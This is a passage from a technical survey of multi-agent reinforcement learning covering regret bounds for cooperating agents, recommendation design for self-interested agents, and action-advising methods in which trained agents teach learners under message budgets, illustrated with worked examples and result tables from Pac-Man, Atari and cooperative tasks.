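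In every state, the first agent runs a small learning algorithm that favours actions that would have done well against the partner's recent policies. It has to discount old episodes because the partner's policy has since changed. One version restarts the algorithm at regular intervals. Restarting can change the agent's behaviour abruptly, which a human partner might dislike, so a second version averages over many recent periods of different lengths.

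Regret here is the reward lost compared with the best fixed policy against everything the partner actually did. Radanovic and colleagues show that it grows no faster than

$$T^{\max\{1-3\alpha/7,\;1/4\}}.$$

For $\alpha=1$ this is $T^{4/7}$, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. If $\alpha=0$, the partner can change by a fixed amount every time, and no efficient algorithm can bring the average regret towards zero unless a well-known problem about finding patterns in noisy data is easier than researchers think.

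Low regret doesn't guarantee that the team does well, because the partner might have behaved much better if the first agent had acted differently. Radanovic and colleagues therefore add a condition called smoothness. It requires that the first agent's half of an optimal pair of policies still earns at least $\lambda\cdot\text{OPT}-\mu\cdot V$ against any policy of the partner, where OPT is the optimum and $V$ is what the team earns with any other policy of the first agent. An agent with almost no regret does at least as well as it would have done with its optimal half, so its average reward satisfies $V\ge\lambda\cdot\text{OPT}-\mu V$. Rearranging gives

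$$V\ge\frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\,\text{OPT},$$

ignoring some terms that vanish when there are many long episodes.

Stone and colleagues' table is an example without smoothness. The leader's half of the best pair is $a_2$, which earns nothing against $b_0$, so $\lambda$ can't be greater than zero and the guarantee is empty. An agent that only minimises regret could play $a_0$ against $b_0$ forever. It would have no regret, since 25 is the most it can get against $b_0$, but the team would never reach 40. To reach 40, the agent has to accept lower rewards against its partner's present behaviour in order to change that behaviour.

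*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) considers a leader that does not itself know the shared reward. In each episode, the leader commits to a policy, and the follower's response gives the leader evidence about the reward.

### Recommendations to agents with other goals

In *Action Recommendations for Sequentially Rational Strategic Agents*, Sun and Nayyar (2026) study an adviser (the "designer") that can only make recommendations to two agents. The designer and the agents all have different rewards. Everyone sees the same state and history, so the designer has no extra information to give the agents. It can still coordinate them by drawing a pair of actions at random and telling each agent its own action.

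Suppose two boats fish in one bay. If both fish lightly, each earns 6. If only one fishes heavily, it earns 7 and the other earns 2. If both fish heavily, they ruin the bay and earn nothing. A designer wants the highest total, which is 12, when both fish lightly. If the boats shared that goal, the designer could tell both to fish lightly every time. But each boat wants to maximize its own earnings, and if it knows the other will fish lightly, it can earn 7 instead of 6 by fishing heavily.

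The designer can get round this by sometimes telling one boat, chosen at random, to fish heavily. Let $x$ be the probability that it tells both to fish lightly, and $y$ the probability of each of the two mixed recommendations, so that $x+2y=1$. A boat told to fish lightly doesn't know what the other has been told. It obeys if

$$6x+2y\ge7x+0y,$$

which means that $x$ can be at most one half. A boat told to fish heavily knows that the other will fish lightly, so it obeys gladly. The best total is $\tfrac12\times12+\tfrac12\times9=10.5$, which is 1.5 less than if the boats shared the designer's goal.

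Sun and Nayyar extend this condition to many rounds. Following the recommendation must be each agent's best choice after every possible history, taking later rewards into account. Like Dimitrakakis and colleagues, they work backwards from the last round and solve linear programs in which the recommended action must look best to the agent that receives it.

The mathematics is similar because the nervous driver and the fishing boats both act on their own estimates of what is best. But the car could remove its constraint by correcting the human's belief. The boats already know the payoffs, so a designer that wants them to fish lightly more often has to change what they earn. In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which considers followers whose actions don't affect one another, a leader offers each follower an extra reward for taking certain actions in certain states, and the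 follower then plans with the modified reward.

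## A teacher with a limited number of messages

If a partner does as it is told, the leader doesn't need to change the partner's beliefs or rewards. The main constraint is then how often the leader can speak. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) gave this problem its standard form, action advising. A trained agent, the teacher, watches a student learn the same task from scratch. Up to $n$ times, the teacher may name the action its own policy would take in the student's current state, and the student takes that action.

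The teacher can't read or rewrite the student's estimates. They may use different learning algorithms and describe the world differently, but they must have the same set of actions. Torrey and Taylor hoped that such teachers would eventually coach people, who have limited patience for advice, in computer games. They also thought that too much advice might hinder a student that was very different from its teacher.

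### How an order becomes a lesson

Each message is an order with no explanation, but the student can still learn from what happens when it obeys. With Q-learning, an advised step goes as follows.

1. The student reaches state $s$, where its own estimates favour some action.
2. The teacher names another action $a$, and the student takes it.
3. The student observes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
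4. It moves its estimate for $a$ towards what it has just observed:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the adjustment. The student would have made the same update if it had tried $a$ by chance, so Torrey and Taylor describe advice as a lucky kind of exploration.

Suppose a student values going left at 0 and going right at 2. The teacher tells it to go left, which earns 10 and ends the episode. With $\alpha=0.5$, the student's estimate for left rises to 5, and next time it goes left without help. With $\alpha=0.1$, the estimate rises only to 1, so the student still prefers right. A second message raises it to 1.9 and a third to 2.71, so this student needs three messages before it prefers left.

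The student's starting estimates also affect how soon it repeats an advised action. If the student begins by valuing every untried action at 20, obeying the order with $\alpha=0.5$ lowers its estimate for left from 20 to 15. The student will then try right before it goes back to left. Torrey and Taylor found that students with optimistic estimates put off repeating advised actions in this way, and therefore gave their students low starting estimates.

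### Where to spend two messages

In many tasks a few decisions matter far more than the rest. Torrey and Taylor measure the importance of a state by the gap between the teacher's values for the best and worst actions:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a).$$

If the teacher knows which action the student intends to take, it can use the value of that action instead of the value of the worst action. The gap is then how much the student is about to lose, assuming the student acts like the teacher afterwards.

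In this constructed example, a student passes through five states and the teacher has two messages. The values are the teacher's.

| State | Best action | Intended action | Worst action | Best minus worst | Best minus intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

In early advising, the teacher sends its messages as soon as possible, in states 1 and 2, and saves the student 1 point. In importance advising, the teacher waits for states where $I(s)$ reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 8, it sends messages in states 2 and 3 and saves the student 4 points, but the message in state 2 is wasted because the student would have chosen correctly without it.

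Mistake correction avoids this waste by having the student announce its intended action. With the same threshold, the teacher speaks in states 3 and 4 and saves 11 points. If it applied a threshold of 6 to the last column instead, it would speak in states 4 and 5 and save 13 points, the most two messages can save here.

Students can't always announce what they are about to do. In predictive advising, the teacher trains a classifier on the student's past choices and sends a correction when the predicted action is a mistake. A wrong prediction can waste a message or leave a real mistake uncorrected.

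These totals count only the immediate value of better actions, which comes from directing. None of the rules accounts for how often the student will return to a state. If the student will see state 5 a thousand times and state 4 only once, a lesson in state 5 is worth far more, even though state 4 has the larger gap. The rules also depend on the teacher's values being accurate, which is doubtful if the teacher is still learning too.

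### Pac-Man with a thousand messages

Torrey and Taylor tested these rules in the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding four ghosts. One kind of student represented the game with 16 simple features and could learn to score about 2,600 points. The other used 7 carefully designed features and could reach about 3,800. The teacher could send at most 1,000 messages over 1,000 games of training, and a single well-played game takes roughly twice that many steps.

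The researchers regularly paused training to test the student without its teacher, so the scores reflect what the student had learned and exclude any points it gained just by obeying the teacher.

When teacher and student used the same features and learning algorithm, every rule significantly helped the 16-feature student. Mistake correction and predictive advising helped it most, with no significant difference between them. Early advising did not significantly help the 7-feature student, but the other rules did, and mistake correction again helped most. This student benefited from widely spaced advice. Its best mistake-correcting teacher spread its messages over 100 games, whereas teachers of 16-feature students did best when they used most of theirs in the first 10.

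A 16-feature teacher could also help a 7-feature student by correcting its mistakes, and the student went on to outperform the teacher. When a 7-feature teacher advised a 16-feature student, the teacher predicted only 61 percent of the student's moves, and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising.

Advice made less difference in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Teachers could send at most 100 messages. Students chose among three actions, and the teachers correctly predicted between 44 and 59 percent of their choices, so predictive advising lost most of its advantage.

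The comparison somewhat favours the rules with thresholds. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pair of teacher and student and reported the best, while early advising had nothing to tune. A teacher with only one chance to teach a student can't choose its threshold this way.

### A good player can be a poor teacher

The teacher's value for an action assumes that the teacher will choose all later actions. A student that receives only occasional advice soon goes back to its own policy. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that the best action for the teacher may then be bad advice for the student.

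Suppose a bold route earns a skilled player 400 points and a safe route earns anyone 100. The skilled player should take the bold route. But a novice who would complete it only one time in five, and otherwise earn nothing, would average 80 points. The safe route is better advice for a novice unless they would succeed on the bold route at least a quarter of the time.

To find out what makes a good teacher, Fachantidis and colleagues trained six agents to play Pac-Man. Five used Q-learning with different discount factors. The sixth used R-learning, which judges actions by how they compare with the agent's average reward per step. Each then advised students every fourth step until it had sent 1,000 messages.

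The best player, with a discount factor of 0.9, averaged 3,634 points. But the best teachers were the Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.999, which averaged 2,608, and the R-learner, which had the lowest average at 2,493. The R-learner improved the scores of all five kinds of student. One Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.2 significantly harmed a student with the same discount factor, so being similar to the student did not guarantee good teaching.

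The two best teachers had the steadiest scores. Fachantidis and colleagues measured steadiness by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which was 0.28 for both teachers, 0.33 for the best player and 0.47 for the harmful teacher. A policy with steady results may suit occasional advice because it depends less on a precise sequence of later actions.

A follow-up test with 30 separately trained Q-learners gave weaker support. A teacher's coefficient of variation correlated with its student's score at −0.3, which was statistically significant. The teacher's own average score correlated with the student's at 0.3, which was just short of significance. Steadiness is therefore worth checking, but this test doesn't show that it predicts teaching much better than the average score does.

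A teacher that sees more than its student can also teach it the wrong thing. Suppose two junctions look identical to the student, which meets them equally often. Going left is worth 10 at the first and 0 at the second, while going right is worth 6 at both. The teacher can tell the junctions apart, so it rightly says "left" at the first, which gains 4 points. But the student can learn only one value for left, which averages 5, so on its own it should always go right. Following the advice earns more at the first junction, but learning from it to go left at both would lower the student's average reward from 6 to 5. Fachantidis and colleagues therefore argue that the ideal standard for a teacher is the best policy the student could sustain by itself.

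### Learning when to speak

Fachantidis and colleagues also developed Q-Teaching, in which the teacher learns when to spend its messages. It keeps one set of values for playing the game and another for choosing between advice and silence. Silence earns the teacher nothing, while advising earns it

$$r_T=Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,\hat a),$$

where $a^*$ is the advised action and $\hat a$ is either the worst action or the one the student intended. The teacher also takes into account its remaining budget and how far the student's training has progressed. It learns over 500 sessions, each with a new student.

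The table shows average scores over 1,000 games of training, with 30 trials for each method. In Zimmer's method, an earlier one, the teacher learns from the student's rewards and a bonus for reaching the goal quickly.

| Method | Knows the intended action | 16-feature student | 7-feature student |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 1,485 | 3,080 |
| Early advising | No | 1,910 | 3,113 |
| Importance advising | No | 2,027 | 3,162 |
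| Q-Teaching, worst action | No | 2,048 | 3,116 |
| Q-Teaching, worst action | Yes | 2,103 | 3,235 |
| Q-Teaching, intended action | Yes | 2,062 | 3,222 |
| Zimmer's method | Yes | 2,145 | 3,218 |
| Mistake correction | Yes | 2,086 | 3,430 |

For the weaker student, getting any advice mattered far more than which method was used. For the stronger student, mistake correction was significantly better than every other method, and methods without access to the student's intended action were not significantly better than no advice.

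Q-Teaching's main advantage was faster training. Its sessions lasted an average of 18 to 42 student games, because a session can end when the messages run out, while sessions with Zimmer's method had to run for all 1,000. Q-Teaching also doesn't need a hand-tuned threshold, which mistake correction does.

When $\hat a$ in the Q-Teaching reward is the intended action, the teacher earns nothing by advising in a state where the student has already learned to choose well. The teacher is therefore rewarded for correcting mistakes but not for preventing them. This version did slightly worse than the one based on the worst action. Fachantidis and colleagues attribute this to its reward changing as the student learns.

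### One message for many states

The students described so far keep only the estimates they updated after following advice, not the advice itself. In *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020) observe that performing an action once in a noisy environment may not be enough to master it. Their students, which could explore, ask for advice or reuse earlier advice, significantly outperformed students that couldn't reuse advice.

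A student can store advice in a table if the task has few states, but in most video games it rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021) gave the student a second neural network that learns from stored screens and advice to predict what the teacher would advise.

The student also needs a test for when to rely on these predictions. It runs the second network 100 times on the same screen, randomly switching off some of the network's units each time, a technique called dropout. If the results vary little, the student treats the screen as familiar. In about half of its games, it follows the predicted advice on familiar screens where it would otherwise have explored at random.

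İlhan and colleagues tested this in three Atari games. The student received 10,000 messages at the start of 3 million training steps. The scores are averages over three runs, with advice and reuse switched off during testing.

| Game | No advice | Advice without reuse | Advice with reuse | Times reused | Matched the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 1,022 | 1,096 | 1,113 | 67,198 | 54% |
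| Freeway | 26.9 | 30.4 | 31.3 | 104,770 | 85% |
| Pong | −2.8 | 6.7 | 13.4 | 72,581 | 68% |

The student reused each message seven to ten times on average. In Enduro, reuse barely changed the final score, but the student learned much faster. Reusing messages helped even though almost half of the predictions were wrong, probably because those predictions replaced random actions rather than the student's best choices.

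A follow-up by İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021), *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation*, also used the second network to decide when to ask for advice. The student saved its messages for unfamiliar screens, set its own threshold for familiarity, and kept reusing advice long after its main period of exploration. With 25,000 messages for 5 million steps, it reused advice on 17.9 percent of steps in Freeway, or about 36 times per message.

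In the game Q*bert, students that used all their messages at the start and never reused the advice averaged 2,278 points, below the 3,155 of students without advice. The full method reached 3,814, slightly above the teacher's 3,705. Most of this improvement came from reusing advice for longer, since students that did so but still asked for all their advice at the start scored 3,764. Each method had only three runs, and scores varied by several hundred points, so small differences here mean little.

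The student stores advice in its memory, so a message can improve later choices even before the student's main estimates have adjusted. But the student also copies a bad message many times, and the familiarity check can't detect the error because it only tests whether the student has seen a similar screen before.

### When the adviser may be wrong

Fire crews use a simulator called Farsite to predict how wildfires will spread, but it performs poorly in some conditions, such as extreme downslope winds. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) studies how several learning agents can use such an adviser without knowing how good it is. Advice is unlimited and carries no penalty. The agents may have the same reward or different ones.

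Each agent follows the adviser with probability $\varepsilon'$, acts at random with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise takes the action that looks best given what it expects the others to do. Both probabilities fall during training. The agents learn from every result much as the student who was told to go left did, except that their estimates are for joint actions.

*Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* proves that these estimates converge to the values of a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. The proof requires that:

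- the agents try every joint action in every state infinitely often, and rewards are bounded;
- their learning rates shrink, but slowly enough that they never stop learning too soon;
- they eventually always choose the action that looks best;
- in every state, the equilibrium of the game formed by the current estimates is either the best outcome for every agent or a saddle point, where each agent would benefit if the others deviated.

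The adviser does not have to meet any condition and could even be trying to do harm. Bad advice changes which actions the agents try, but they still see the real rewards. Once the adviser's influence has faded, they act on their own estimates. This protection requires the agents to keep exploring, which Stone and Kraus's greedy learner does not do.

The guarantee doesn't show that advice helps, because it also holds for agents with no adviser. Nor does it limit the delay that bad advice can cause. If $\varepsilon'$ starts at 0.8 and falls steadily to zero over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, the agent will follow the adviser on about 40,000 steps, however bad the advice is. The proof also requires exploration to continue forever, but the algorithm reduces $\varepsilon$ by a constant amount after each episode, and exploration stops if $\varepsilon$ reaches zero.

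Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues therefore recommend testing the adviser before training begins. The agents estimate the value of each action, assuming that everyone follows the adviser from then on. In the paper's example, two agents earn 2 each time they choose a certain pair of actions, and the learning rate and discount factor are both 0.9. The first update gives that pair a value of 1.8. The next update would give 3.44 if the agents were sure to choose the pair again, but it gives only 2.34 if the adviser recommends each agent's two actions equally often.

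The agents then compare the total reward from this test, $CR$, with the total under a random adviser, $RCR$, and the maximum possible, $MCR$. This determines how often they follow the adviser at the start of training:

$$\varepsilon'_0=\frac{CR-RCR}{MCR-RCR}.$$

If random advice earns 20, the maximum is 100 and the adviser earns 60, the agents begin by following it half the time.

This test requires extra experience and an estimate of the maximum reward. It also gives the adviser a single score for the whole task. A fire simulator that is excellent in light winds and dangerously wrong in strong ones would get a middling score, and the agents would start out trusting it too little in light winds and too much in strong ones.

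## Teammates that learn when and what to advise

In a team where everyone is still learning, each member is reliable in some situations and not in others, like the fire simulator. Suppose two new robots clean a house, and one has spent its time in the kitchen and the other in the garage. Each can help the other, but only in the room it knows. *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (da Silva, Glatt and Costa, 2017) has each agent in such a team judge its own knowledge separately for each state. No agent has to be an expert, and any agent can both ask for advice and give it.

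### Asking when unsure, answering when experienced

An agent that has visited state $s$ a total of $n(s)$ times asks its teammates for advice with probability

$$P_{\text{ask}}(s)=(1+\upsilon_a)^{-\sqrt{n(s)}}.$$

A teammate that receives the request looks up its own experience of the same state and answers with probability

$$P_{\text{give}}(s)=1-(1+\upsilon_g)^{-\Psi(s)}.$$

The constants $\upsilon_a$ and $\upsilon_g$ set how quickly these probabilities change. In the simpler version, the teammate's confidence $\Psi(s)$ is $\log_2 n(s)$. If the agents keep action values, $\Psi(s)$ can instead be $\sqrt{n(s)}$ times the gap between the teammate's best and worst values. Torrey and Taylor used this gap to measure state importance. An agent that gets several answers follows the majority. Each agent has one budget for receiving advice and another for giving it.

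With the constants from the experiments, the probabilities are as follows.

| Visits to the state | Asks | Answers, counting visits only | Answers, value gap 0.1 | Answers, value gap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0% | 9% | 37% |
| 4 | 44% | 56% | 17% | 60% |
| 16 | 20% | 80% | 31% | 84% |
| 64 | 4% | 91% | 52% | 97% |

In a simulated football game, three learners attacked a goal defended by the program of a former RoboCup champion. The team received a reward of 1 for a goal and -1 if the goalkeeper caught the ball or it left the field. Every 20 games, the researchers switched off advice and measured how often the team scored. Learners whose confidence was based on visits and value gaps scored significantly more often than unadvised ones from about game 1,400 until training ended at game 5,000. They used less than 40 percent of their budget of 1,000 messages.

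Torrey and Taylor's importance rule did badly in this comparison, where each learner had a fixed teammate as its teacher. Between about games 100 and 750, the team scored less often than one without advice, and it used up its whole advice budget in that period. The gap between a beginner's action values depends heavily on which actions it tried first, so a large gap is a poor reason to give advice. Letting these teachers see the student's intended action made results worse in the long run. The budget lasted longer, but more of the advice was misleading.

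Like the familiarity check for stored advice, a visit count can't detect bad advice, and da Silva and colleagues call it a very coarse estimate of how good a policy is. Their rule also determines only when the teammate gives advice. The teammate always advises what it would do in the student's place.

### Two learning problems, one inside the other

Omidshafiei and colleagues developed Learning to Coordinate and Teach Reinforcement (LeCTR), an algorithm in which agents learn both when to advise each other and what to advise. LeCTR separates the task problem, in which two agents learn to earn the shared reward, from the advising problem, in which they learn to speed up each other's learning. The task is a Dec-POMDP, so each agent sees only its own observations.

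Each agent has three policies. Its task policy chooses its actions in the task. Its student policy determines whether it asks for help, based on its own observation and action values. Its teacher policy determines whether it advises its teammate and what it says, based on the teammate's observation and both agents' action values for that observation. An agent can ask for help with its own situation and advise on its teammate's in the same round.

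Training alternates between two phases.

1. The agents start the task from scratch and learn it with the current student and teacher policies. After each advised action, they update their task policies, and the program records a measure of how much the advised agent learned.
2. The program uses these records to improve the student and teacher policies. Then it wipes the task policies and returns to the first phase.

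The second phase trains all the advising policies together, with the sum of both agents' progress as the reward. After training, each agent uses its advising policies independently.

### The wrong pay for a teacher

It would seem natural to pay the adviser in the reward that everyone wants. Omidshafiei and colleagues warn against this.

For example, suppose a student practises for ten rounds before it has to work alone. Going left is worth 10 and going right is worth 0, but the student values left at 10 and right at 20. Its learning rate is 0.5. One adviser orders it to go left every time. The practice rounds earn 100, but the student never tries right, so it still values right at 20 and goes right as soon as it is alone.

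Another adviser orders the student to go right twice, which is the wrong action, and then left eight times. The two wrong moves lower the student's estimate for right from 20 to 10 and then to 5. Practice earns only 80, but the student now chooses correctly by itself. An adviser trained on task reward would learn to behave like the first one, because that reward doesn't include the improvement in the student's memory.

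The same thing happened in the researchers' own test, a game in which two agents choose between two actions for five rounds. When they used task reward to train the advisers, the reward earned under advice rose steadily. But task policies trained with those advisers performed poorly alone, because the advisers always named the best action and never had the students explore.

The first adviser would be better only if it were always available. LeCTR is meant to train agents that eventually don't need advice at every step, so it requires another way to reward advice.

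### Six measures of progress

They tried six measures, all calculated after the student follows a piece of advice:

- **Joint value gain** is the rise in the team's expected task reward after the student's update.
- **Q-teaching reward** is the reward from Fachantidis and colleagues' method, based on the action the student intended.
- **Loss gain** is the fall in the student's training loss, the quantity its learning algorithm tries to minimise.
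- **Loss gradient gain** is the squared size of the gradient of that loss, which indicates how strongly the experience pushes the student to change.
- **Temporal-difference gain** is the fall in the student's error when it predicts future reward.
- **Value estimation gain** is 1 if the student's own estimate of its best action exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

The experiments included two navigation tasks besides the five-round game. In Hallway, two agents in a corridor of 17 squares earn a reward of 1 if they reach opposite goals. Room is similar but uses a 17-by-5 grid. The table gives the average value of the agents' final task policies. The single-agent methods (early and importance advising) had an advantage because their teachers were teammates' policies already trained to expert level.

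| Method | Five-round game | Hallway | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 2.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Early advising | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Importance advising | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Confidence from visits | 2.49 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Confidence from visits and value gaps | 1.88 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| LeCTR, joint value gain | 4.16 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| LeCTR, Q-teaching reward | 4.52 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| LeCTR, loss gain | 3.88 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
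| LeCTR, loss gradient gain | 4.41 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| LeCTR, temporal-difference gain | 3.36 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| LeCTR, value estimation gain | 4.52 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Value estimation gain performed best and gave the fastest learning. The area under the learning curve, measured without advice, was 71 in Hallway and 79 in Room, compared with 36 and 22 for agents without teaching. Its final value in Hallway was 0.77, which at a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a reward about five steps away. Importance advising's final value of 0.67 corresponds to about eight steps, and those agents did settle on more distant goals.

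In Hallway, the other five measures all produced advisers that were worse than no adviser at all. Joint value gain directly measures whether the team has improved, but in practice it was very noisy and required playing out whole games after each piece of advice. Omidshafiei and colleagues suspect that the all-or-nothing threshold worked best because it filters out such noise.

The winning measure has an obvious weakness, though, because it relies on the student's own estimates. In the constructed example, with a threshold of 8, it would reward the adviser even if the student never discovered that going right is worthless, since the student's mistaken estimate of 20 already exceeds the threshold. The measure presumably works best with students whose estimates start low and rise as they find reward. The researchers also chose it by comparing results on the same three games that they used to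 compare LeCTR with its rivals, so the final figures are probably too favourable to LeCTR.

### The right advice for a different role

Two robots stand in the middle of a corridor, and the team earns 1 if they finish at opposite ends. Robot A has learned to go left while its partner goes right, so it values left at 1 and right at 0. Robot B has just lost its memory and asks A what to do. If A recommends the action its own policy would take there, B also goes left and the team earns nothing. If B chose by coin toss instead, the team would earn 0.5 on average.

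The usual rules for choosing when to speak do not help. A has been there many times, and the gap between its values is as large as it can be, so it answers whether the rule uses experience or importance. The advice itself is wrong, because what A should do in that position depends on what B is doing, and A's answer no longer applies once B takes A's position. In the football game, copying a teammate was less risky because the three attackers had the same actions and were largely interchangeable.

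A LeCTR teacher can learn to advise B to move right, because its advice does not have to match its own policy and its reward depends on B's progress. In Hallway, the trained agents advised each other to move in opposite directions and also advised some exploratory moves.

Omidshafiei and colleagues also tested agents with different controls. In versions of Room, they rotated one agent's action numbers, so the number that meant "up" to one agent meant "left" to the other. Importance advising then produced no learning, because teachers sent the numbers that would have worked for themselves. The visit-based rule did reasonably well, mainly because its students sometimes ignored their teammates and explored. LeCTR learned fastest at every rotation.

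A penalty for messages produced a division of labour. Without one, both agents in Hallway gave advice. When each message reduced the advising reward by 0.5, one agent did most of the advising and the other usually stayed silent. Two messages reduce the reward by 1, which is the most that a successful piece of advice can add under value estimation gain.

### What it takes to train an adviser

The main drawback is that the agents have to learn the task repeatedly so that the advisers can practise teaching it. In Hallway, the advising policies stabilised after roughly four to six rounds of training. If training takes five complete learning sessions and a taught team then learns in half the usual time, the advisers must teach ten later teams before the time saved equals the time spent training. A team that needs to learn one task once would do better to learn it without training advisers first.

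The case for LeCTR is therefore stronger if advisers can be reused. In one test, agents that knew one layout of Room had to learn a mirrored one. Their advisers had trained on a different pair of layouts. The area under the learning curve was 68 with these advisers and 24 without advice. The layouts were all reflections of the same room, so this is weak evidence that advisers would help on new tasks.

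LeCTR was also built for two agents. With more, a student has to combine conflicting advice or choose whom to ask, a problem the researchers leave for later work. And the teacher needs to see the student's action values. Two programs can exchange these without revealing everything they have learned, but a person can't supply a list of numbers at every step, and some learning algorithms don't keep action values.

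### Students with neural networks

LeCTR's students learn from each experience once, as soon as it occurs, so the effect of a piece of advice is easy to measure. Deep-learning students usually store their experiences and train on random batches of them. An update may therefore combine recent advice with older advice, and rewarding the teacher based on the student's latest improvement would credit or blame it for the wrong advice.

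Kim, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Hierarchical Teaching Policies for Cooperative Agents*, solve this with a disposable copy of the students:

1. The teachers advise for a whole episode.
2. The program copies the students' task policies and trains the copies briefly on that episode alone.
3. The copies then practise without any advice.
4. The teachers' reward depends on how well the copies do.

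Older experiences can't affect this result, because the copies never train on them. The original students keep both the advised and the practice experience for their own training.

This also refines the argument about pay. One of the rewards that Kim and colleagues consider is simply the task reward that the copies earn during practice. That is a reasonable wage for a teacher because the copies earn it after the advice has stopped. (Researchers have since trained language-model teachers on student progress too.)

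Their teachers recommend sub-goals that each cover several steps, instead of single actions. A separate low-level policy works out how to reach each sub-goal, so agents with different actions can advise each other. Kim and colleagues report faster team learning in larger tasks where earlier methods failed. But teachers still have to plan very far ahead. If students need 500 episodes to learn a task, a teacher has to plan over all 500 instead of the single episode a student plans over.

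Visit counts are also of little use to such students, whose observations rarely repeat exactly. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2019) replaces the visit count with two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on the observations the agent trains on, so the mismatch between them is small for familiar situations and large for new ones. An agent asks for advice when its mismatch is above 10 and gives advice when its mismatch is below 3.

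The test used three agents that had to cover three landmarks on a 10 by 10 grid. When the agents had trained for different lengths of time, advice made little difference, and final scores were 0.86 to 0.88 with or without it. Advice helped more when the agents had trained on different layouts. With up to 5,000 early messages each, the area under the learning curve rose from 105.5 to 112.7, and the final score rose from 0.86 to 0.89. Importance advising again gave no clear benefit overall. Budgets of 10,000 messages or more all gave the same results because the agents stopped asking before they ran out.

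### Students who start with different skills

The previous methods mostly begin with a team of beginners. Shi (2025), in *Experience-Based Action Advising for Multi-Agent Teaming*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, considers a team with one expert and students who each know part of the job. In Shi's example, a firefighter is at a collapsed house with two neighbours, an engineer and a nurse. The firefighter could teach either of them anything, but it makes sense to let the engineer clear debris and the nurse give first aid.

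One of the test tasks is a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Three agents make onion soup, tomato soup and a soup with both, and are rewarded as a team when they deliver all three in order. The jobs are onion chef, tomato chef and server. The teacher has already learned a good policy for each job. To judge a student $i$, it compares the student's action probabilities $\pi_i$ with its own policy $\pi^j_*$ for job $j$:

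$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_i}\big[\log \pi^j_*(a\mid s)\big].$$

Suppose that in one state a student fetches an onion with probability 0.8 and a plate with probability 0.2. The teacher's onion chef would take these actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and its server with 0.1 and 0.9. Using natural logarithms, the student scores −0.54 as a chef and −1.86 as a server, so at least in this state it is more like a chef.

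The teacher treats each possible assignment of jobs as an arm of a bandit. It tries the assignments for a while, favouring those that score well or that it has tried less often, and then keeps the best. From then on it advises each student on its assigned job. It gives no advice where the student already acts much as the teacher would. Elsewhere, the probability that it advises falls steadily to zero, so every student has to finish learning without help.

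Trying a bad arm here can damage the student's existing skills as well as lose reward, whereas in an ordinary bandit it leaves the arms unchanged. In a two-agent rescue task, Shi took a student that could already treat victims and gave it advice on clearing rubble. The student lost its old skill and only slowly acquired the new one. Even the short trial period caused a slight loss of skill. In one of the three-agent rescue teams, that loss kept the method from matching a teacher that had used the right assignment from the start.

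Advice during the trial period is still necessary. Without it, students often didn't reach the states where their skills would show, and the teacher failed to tell their skills apart in four of the six three-agent teams.

In the three-agent rescue task, tailored advice worked much better than having everyone, including the teacher, keep learning together. In Overcooked, learning together did about as well as advice when the teacher's job left the students free to use their skills, and the team improved faster at first. Advice seems to matter most when students are unlikely to find the reward by themselves. Each comparison used only five runs. The method needs a designer to divide the task in advance into as many jobs as there are agents. The number of ways to assign those jobs grows from 6 for three agents to 720 for six.

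### Advice that leaves the choice to the student

Most action advising replaces the student's action with the teacher's. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this because overriding a learner's policy might delay its learning. Its agents instead send each other selected experiences and keep choosing their own actions. Sharing experiences can take a lot of communication. When da Silva and colleagues let their football-playing agents share successful episodes, the budget of 1,000 ran out after about 80 games.

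*CCKS* (Zu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) keeps the advice about actions but lets the student decide how to use it. Each agent compresses its observation into a short summary, and training pushes teammates' summaries of the same game towards agreement. A student gives more weight to teachers that are sure of their choice and whose summaries resemble its own. It combines their action probabilities into a score for every action. If it is about to take one of the $K$ lowest-scoring actions, it draws again from its own policy, which may give the same action.

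Averaged over five runs in StarCraft battles and simulated football, teams using this method learned faster and performed better overall than both unadvised learners and teams using da Silva and colleagues' confidence rule. With a large $K$, the agents learned quickly at first but finished worse, apparently because they explored too little.

The weight depends on the difference between the summaries multiplied by the teacher's uncertainty, so a teacher with almost no uncertainty gets nearly the highest possible weight even when its situation is very different from the student's. An overconfident teammate could therefore still mislead a student.

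Zu and colleagues also add a bonus to the student's reward for taking actions that its teachers favour:

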